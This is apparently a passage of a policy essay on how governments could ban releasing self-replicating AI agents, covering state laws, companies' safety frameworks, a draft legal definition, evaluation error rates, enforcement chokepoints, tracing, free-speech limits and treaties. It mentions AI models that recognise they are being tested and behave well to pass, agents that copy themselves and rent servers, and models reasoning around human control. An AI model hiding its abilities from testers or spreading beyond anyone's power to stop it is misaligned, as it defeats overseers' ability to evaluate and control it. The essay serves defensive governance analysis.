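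The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), enacted in July 2026, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires a disclosure statement like New York's from 2027. From 2028 it also requires a yearly audit by an independent firm, which neither California nor New York does (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The maximum fines are the same as New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

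The audit partly addresses the objection in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California had no systematic way to verify compliance. But the auditors judge only whether a company has met the act's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework, not whether a model is safe to release.

*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes all three laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. There is no comprehensive federal law, and the White House accord that AI companies signed in September is voluntary, according to *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* (CBS News). *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from July, defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, including the part about evading control.

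That bill would also stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. A state ban on certain releases would not obviously fall into any of these three areas. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors are rewriting it, and that one of them now wants state laws that are more protective to survive.

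### Replication in the companies' own frameworks

All three states can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. If a company promised in its framework not to release a model that could replicate itself, releasing one would be a violation. But the company could change its promise first, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. So the laws' effect on replicating agents depends largely on what companies choose to put in their frameworks, and the leading American companies now write less about replication there than they once did.

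Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, made early signs of autonomous replication one of the triggers for a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. In 2024 the company concluded that the ability did not by itself require those protections, and reduced it to a "checkpoint" that would lead to more testing. The policy's third version, in February 2026, dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*.

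OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked "model autonomy". A model that could survive and replicate in the outside world without help would have reached the highest level, Critical, and OpenAI promised to stop developing any model that stayed at that level after safeguards. The second version, in April 2025, moved replication to a list of research categories, which don't delay a release.

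OpenAI said it would track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A replicating agent seems clearly irremediable, so OpenAI probably doubted whether the threat was plausible or measurable yet. The Palisade and Toronto experiments of 2026 have weakened both doubts.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, included a warning level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. Such a model is almost exactly the self-funding agent. The second version, published in February 2025, omitted this level and added levels for models able to reason their way around human control. In its announcement, the company explained the additions, including security recommendations, but said little about what it had removed.

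There is a reasonable case for these changes, because replication does no damage by itself and an agent that spreads by hacking needs abilities that the companies still test for. But an agent that rents its servers honestly may not need those abilities, and existing criminal law also misses it. By contrast, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* still treated self-replication as a separate area of risk in February 2026 and added a new test for it.

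### Drafting a definition

The simplest rule would be: "Nobody may release a program that copies itself to other computers." The table tests it on six cases.

| Case | Result under the simple rule | Should the law forbid it? | Clause the case forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup service | Forbidden, because a backup of a whole disk includes the backup program | No | The copies must run, and must be able to make further running copies |
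| Program that adds servers under load | Forbidden, because it starts running copies of itself | No | The rule does not apply if a named person can stop the copying |
| Software updater that passes new versions between customers' computers | Forbidden, and its maker can't delete copies on computers that are offline | No | The named person must be able to stop further copying, but need not be able to delete every copy |
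| Published weights | Allowed, because a file of numbers copies nothing | Yes, if the model can run a self-spreading agent | Publishing a model counts if tests show that it can do this with widely available tools |
| Research worm on an isolated network | Unclear, because nobody has defined "release" | Not while it stays there | Only an open environment counts, but a reckless escape into one counts too |
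| Self-funding agent | Forbidden, but the clauses above might exempt it if its maker could stop it on the first day | Yes, once nobody can stop it | The power to stop it must last as long as any copy runs, and the hosts' consent is no defence |

With these clauses, the rule becomes:

> Nobody may knowingly or recklessly let a program into an open environment without a permit if the program can start running copies of itself that can do the same. Publishing a model counts as doing this if tests show that the model can operate such a program with widely available tools. The rule does not apply if a named person can stop all further copying for as long as any copy runs. Consent from the owners of the machines the copies run on is not a defence.

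This rule would cover the programmer whose agent damaged the hospital's records, and the police could act on the first day if he had kept no way to stop it. A criminal who kept a working off switch for a worm would be exempt from the rule, but breaking into other people's computers is already a crime.

The rule should define "copy" to include an altered version, a partial one that relies on another machine, and a different model that the agent has set up to continue the same task. The Toronto worm's copies on weaker machines had no language model of their own, so a rule limited to complete copies would not have covered them. In the Palisade experiments, Claude installed Qwen's weights instead of its own.

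The clause on published weights will cause the most argument. Developers of published models could not use the exemption, so in practice the clause would forbid publishing any model that passed the ability test, unless the authority granted a permit.

The test would also need a threshold. If the law counted any success, even against servers with no defences, it would cover many ordinary models. If it required success against strong defences, it might allow the release of a model that could still spread through poorly maintained networks.

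A legislature could leave this clause out, and the rest of the rule would still cover anyone who knowingly or recklessly started an unstoppable agent. It could not extend the rule to living things without changing the wording, which would forbid restocking a river with trout. A rule for organisms would have to be limited to those that are engineered or new to the area, as existing permit laws mostly are.

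### What the test would get wrong

Suppose that developers propose 1,000 releases, 10 of them dangerous. A test that catches 90% of the dangerous releases and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones would catch 9, miss 1, and flag about 50 safe releases. Only about 15% of the 59 or so releases that the authority blocks would be dangerous, and the developers of the safe ones would have good reason to complain.

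The authority can correct many of its false alarms by reviewing the releases it blocked, but it can correct its one miss only if the developer can recall the agent. Otherwise the damage may continue for years, whatever the authority decides later.

This difference should change how strict the test is. Suppose the authority adds a second, equally accurate test and blocks any release that fails either one. If the tests' errors are independent, together they catch 99% of dangerous releases, so the expected number of misses falls from 1 to 0.1, while the number of safe releases blocked rises from about 50 to about 97.

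Suppose blocking a safe release does 2 units of harm. The second test then does an extra 94 units of harm. If a dangerous release does 100 units because the developer can recall it, the second test prevents 0.9 × 100 = 90, slightly less than the harm it adds. If the release does 10,000 units because nobody can recall it, the second test prevents 9,000. An authority should therefore accept many more false alarms for an irreversible release than for an ordinary one.

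These figures assume that the authority knows how often its tests miss a dangerous model. Testers can estimate this only from models they already know to be dangerous. A model that recognises it is being tested, as a few already have, could behave well and pass a test that those models failed.

If half of the ten dangerous models could do this, the first test would catch 4.5 on average and miss 5.5. Together the two tests would still miss about five, because the models that fooled the first would probably fool the second as well.

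The authority might not notice the problem either. With only the first test, the average number of flagged releases would fall from about 59 to 54, and chance would often change the number by that much. To estimate the failure rate better, the authority could ask one group of researchers to train models that hide their abilities, then count how many the testers caught. That estimate would cover only the kinds of hiding that the researchers had thought of.

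An inspector can check who holds the weights, which machines can run them, and whether a named person can cut those machines off, without relying on how the model behaves. This is a good reason to base the ban on whether someone can stop an agent, and to rely on tests of ability mainly for published weights, because nobody will be able to stop the agents that run on them.

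## Whether a ban could be enforced

A single release can put a self-replicating agent permanently beyond control. A ban therefore has to stop nearly everyone who could release one, including people who believe they would be doing good.

### The most optimistic actor decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models situations in which the most optimistic of several actors decides for them all. Each actor wants to act only if the action would benefit the world, and estimates the benefit honestly but with some random error. The actor with the highest estimate may still go ahead with a harmful action, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

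Suppose that 20 laboratories could each release a self-spreading virus, and that releasing it would do harm. None of them is selfish or reckless, but each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging the virus safe to release. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one releases the virus is about 64%. With 100 laboratories, it is over 99%.

Bostrom and colleagues give the real example of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people there could have introduced them, and in 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin did, importing a dozen or two that he expected to do little harm. Australian scientists were still looking for ways to kill the rabbits in 1995, when a virus they were working on escaped from Wardang Island.

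Requiring several laboratories to agree on a release would greatly reduce the danger if they make their mistakes independently. If at least three of the 20 laboratories had to support a release, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 64% to about 8%. If a majority had to support it, the chance would be less than one in a billion. But if the laboratories all relied on the same faulty study, they would all make the same mistake, and a vote would be no safer than letting one of them decide.

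A ban that covered only half of the laboratories would still leave a 40% chance of release, and one that covered 18 of them would leave about 10%. The true risk would probably be higher, because the laboratories that refused to accept the ban would tend to be the ones most in favour of release. Bostrom and colleagues point out that national laws have the same weakness, because the country with the most favourable view of an action is the most likely to allow it.

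Publishing a model's weights greatly increases the number of people who could release a self-spreading agent. If 10,000 people can run a model capable of operating such an agent, and each has only a one in 10,000 chance of releasing one by misjudgement, the chance that somebody does is about 63%. A rule is much easier to enforce against the few developers who could publish the model than against everyone who could run it once published.

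The curse also works in reverse when any one country can block an action. Suppose a gene drive against malaria would do great good, but each of the 20 countries in the mosquito's range can veto it and has a 5% chance of wrongly doing so. The chance that at least one country blocks the drive is again 64%. A majority vote would avoid this, but would let most of the countries impose an irreversible release on the rest.

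Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support a rule of deferring to the group. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them would probably have objected. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue that acting alone has usually helped. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The objection is also weaker against a ban on only a few kinds of release, because it would leave people free to dissent in almost every other way.

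### Where authorities could intervene

Most people who wanted to release an agent would need something from a company, such as a server, payment processing, a model or a piece of DNA. Each of these companies could refuse, or report what it saw.

| Where a check could happen | What the company can see | What gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud hosting | Who pays, which machines they rent and how much data they move | Stolen identities, hacked machines, private hardware and hosts in lax countries |
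| Payment services | Who holds an account, and where the money goes | Private cryptocurrency wallets, or an agent using a person's card as if it were that person |
| Model-sharing sites | Who uploads a model, and the files themselves | File-sharing networks, foreign sites and copies that people have already downloaded |
| DNA synthesis | The sequence and the customer | Suppliers that don't screen, orders split between suppliers, and machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory |

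Hosting companies do not usually inspect what their customers run, and customers have good reasons to want that privacy. An agent that paid its own bills would look much like any other customer. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. Under such a rule, an agent renting machines would need to use a willing person's identity or a stolen one.

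Payment companies have begun to distinguish agents from people. Reid and colleagues describe a Mastercard service, launched in Australia in January 2026, that lets cardholders authorise an AI agent to buy things for them. The shop and the banks involved can tell that an agent made the purchase. This creates a useful record, but only for agents whose owners use the service.

DNA suppliers screen orders by comparing them with the sequences of dangerous germs and toxins, but the screening is patchy. In a test that became public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent the fragments. Screening would also do little against a gene drive, because its main parts, including the Cas9 enzyme, are ordinary laboratory tools. It could work better against mirror bacteria, since few companies make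 mirror-image DNA and an order for a long stretch of it would stand out.

Someone refused by nine hosting companies can go to a tenth, so if 90% of companies check their customers, they will stop fewer than 90% of releases. The same checks could be much more useful after a release. If an agent has a reproduction number of 2 and the checks prevent 60% of new copies, the number falls to 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. This works only if copies choose hosts roughly at random, because an agent that learned which hosts did not check would install most of its copies there.

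### Tracing a release to a person

An investigator would usually start with one copy on one server and trace it back to its source. The hosting company's records may show who rented the server, how they paid and which internet address they connected from. Its connection logs may also show which machine sent the copy. The investigator then asks the owner of that machine for the same records, and repeats this until they reach a copy that no other copy installed. Whoever rented that first machine probably released the agent, unless someone stole their account.

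Each step in tracing a copy back to its origin can fail because a company has deleted its logs, won't cooperate, or is in a country that takes months to answer a request. If investigators complete each step 90% of the time, they will complete a chain of seven steps only about 48% of the time. Starting from several copies helps because all the chains lead back to the same few early machines, but it won't make up for missing records from those machines.

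Tracing an agent's money may be a quick way to find out who released it. Most cryptocurrencies record every payment on a public ledger, so an investigator can often trace the money in an agent's wallet back to the first deposit. If that deposit came from an exchange that checks its customers' identities, a court can order the exchange to name the customer.

Tracing would be easier if agents carried reliable identification. Reid and colleagues explain that a log helps investigators only if they can tie each entry to a particular agent, and no authority issues identities to agents across the open internet. A commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents, but nobody does this for independently run agents. Security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

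Withdrawing an agent's credentials is also difficult, because no central body is in touch with everyone who might check them. Designers can make credentials expire quickly, but Reid and colleagues note that this works badly for long-running agents.

Investigators have had the most success catching careless people. In 2003 they caught an American teenager who had released a version of the Blaster worm, partly because his version contacted a website registered in his name. Nobody has publicly identified the author of Welchia, the worm that removed Blaster. Someone who carelessly lost track of a self-funding agent might be easier to find than either of them, because they would have made little effort to hide.

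Biological evidence often leads investigators to a laboratory instead of a person. After someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the FBI linked the spores to a flask at an army laboratory, but more than 100 people might have had access to its contents. A 2011 scientific review concluded that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

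### Whether Americans have a right to publish weights

Installing an agent on other people's servers is conduct, so a government can ban it without raising serious free-speech problems. A ban on publishing model weights is harder to defend in the United States, because courts may treat software as speech protected by the First Amendment.

The best-known case began in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The US government classed such software with weapons and required a licence to export it. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein. The judges held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, could count as speech because cryptographers used it to exchange ideas. The decision is no longer binding because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to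 rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run AI models, but not the weights. Engineers write, read and discuss the algorithms. The weights are billions of numbers whose purpose is to instruct a machine, and nobody discusses them one by one. Mark and Scher compare the weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, to which the Ninth Circuit did not extend its ruling. No court has settled the question. Scher works at MIRI, which wants a treaty against training powerful models.

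If courts treated weights as speech, a ban on publishing them could be a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. American judges rarely allow these. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. Mark and Scher read that case as allowing such an order only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a federal judge did stop The Progressive, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Bostrom and colleagues use the magazine as an example of the unilateralist's curse, because one small group of journalists decided to reveal a secret that several governments had kept for decades.

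Mark and Scher think a permit system would survive in court more easily than an outright ban. Courts accept licences for speech if the standards are clear, officials decide promptly, applicants can appeal to a judge, and the government has to justify a refusal. The main idea of a release ban is that the developer should have to prove a release is safe, but if weights are speech, the last condition might require American officials to prove it is dangerous.

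Defenders of a ban might not have to prove that disaster was imminent. In 2010 the US Supreme Court upheld a law against helping terrorist groups, even by training them to resolve conflicts peacefully, and it did so without evidence of a planned attack. Mark and Scher infer that courts could accept limits on models that would help people make biological weapons, but they warn that some judges may find the risk of losing control of AI too abstract.

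Critics of regulation object that nobody can separate what a language model does from what it expresses, because its function is to produce language. The First Amendment also protects people who want to receive information, and a government could use safety as an excuse to suppress answers it dislikes. Training models to pass mandatory tests might change what they say on unrelated subjects, since training often has unintended effects. Researchers study weights directly and publish altered versions to demonstrate their findings, which resembles the exchange of ideas that helped Bernstein's case.

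These objections make a ban on publishing weights legally risky, but probably not impossible. Courts that treat code as partly expressive have still let the government regulate what the code does. In 2001, a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. A ban would therefore be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it applied to models based on whether they can operate a self-spreading program, rather than on what they say.

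### Two treaties and how well countries obeyed them

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. Negotiators later drafted rules for inspections, but the United States rejected them in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors could tell weapons work from legitimate research.

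Countries have complied much better with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members could not trade those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so staying out was costly. Chemical companies had substitutes or were developing them, and a fund helped poorer countries switch. Every member of the United Nations joined, and they have phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals.

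Scientists could also detect cheating under the Montreal Protocol by testing the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell.

A treaty on mirror bacteria would have some of the Montreal Protocol's advantages, because chemists can make mirror molecules another way and no industry depends on the bacteria. For AI, governments could restrict trade in the most advanced chips, since only a few companies make them, but models that have copied themselves in experiments run on single chips that companies around the world already own. Hosted models could replace published weights for some uses, but not for a hospital that wants to keep its data on its own machines. Secret AI work would also be hard to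 distinguish from ordinary computing, just as weapons research is hard to distinguish from medical research.

The greatest difference is that a treaty against releasing self-spreading agents could tolerate far less cheating than the Montreal Protocol. Several years of illegal CFC-11 production slightly delayed the recovery of the ozone layer, but the recovery continued once the production stopped. A single illegal release of a self-spreading agent could defeat the purpose of the treaty.

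Some people hope that better inspections could prevent such releases. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggest an international body modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that outsiders could verify and audit limits on advanced AI development. Inspections and audits may work for a few large companies, but they would not reveal what an individual does with published weights.

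*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's website, says a red line on self-replication is easier to define and test than one on something vague, like seeking power. But it concludes that developers of current language models probably could not prove that their systems would never cross such a line. This is another reason for inspectors to check who controls a model rather than rely on its behaviour.

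### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The most detailed recent agreement is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November. It commits developers to mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control", including during training. The phrase "within their control" excludes published weights. On open models, the developers only acknowledged the risk that people will remove safeguards and the importance of dealing with it.

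Hugging Face signed, which matters because so many people download models from its site. The governments that signed included Britain, France and Japan, but not the United States or China. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

The United States and China have agreed mainly to talk. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Before a meeting in Shenzhen in November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also planned to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*.

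Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at that meeting that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". An incident channel could help the two governments respond to an escaped agent, but it would not stop anyone from releasing one.

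The White House accord that AI companies signed in September is voluntary, and other governments are not parties to it. Governments have been reluctant to sign even voluntary pledges with each other. Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI signed its non-binding declaration.

The Global Call set the end of 2026 as the deadline for governments to agree on enforceable red lines. Its organisers also described more modest steps governments could take by then: a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a joint statement by willing governments opening talks on a binding treaty. The Paris Declaration neither bans any kind of AI nor opens treaty talks. On 24 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still asking countries to develop a global framework within a year, according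 to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Somebody could still propose a resolution in the last weeks of 2026, but governments will almost certainly miss the deadline for an enforceable agreement.

### How to test enforcement

Governments could test these controls before relying on them, much as the MIT researchers tested DNA suppliers. Investigators could try to rent suitable servers from 100 hosting companies under invented identities. They could also upload a harmless file labelled as a banned model to several sharing sites and see how soon each site removed it. The companies should not know when the tests will happen, or they would take unusual care.

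A harder exercise would test tracing and shutdown together. With the hosts' consent, one team would start a harmless agent that copied itself across servers in several countries, up to a fixed limit. Another team would have to find every copy, get the hosts to delete them, and identify the person who started the first one. If the second team regularly removed copies faster than the agent could make them, enforcement might contain a careless release that it had failed to prevent.

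No such exercise could show whether a government would act against its own companies or laboratories. The best evidence would be a case like CFC-11, in which foreign scientists found a violation and the country responsible stopped it. To prevent an irreversible release, the country would have to act while the agent was still in the laboratory, so other countries would need a way to learn about the agent before it was released.
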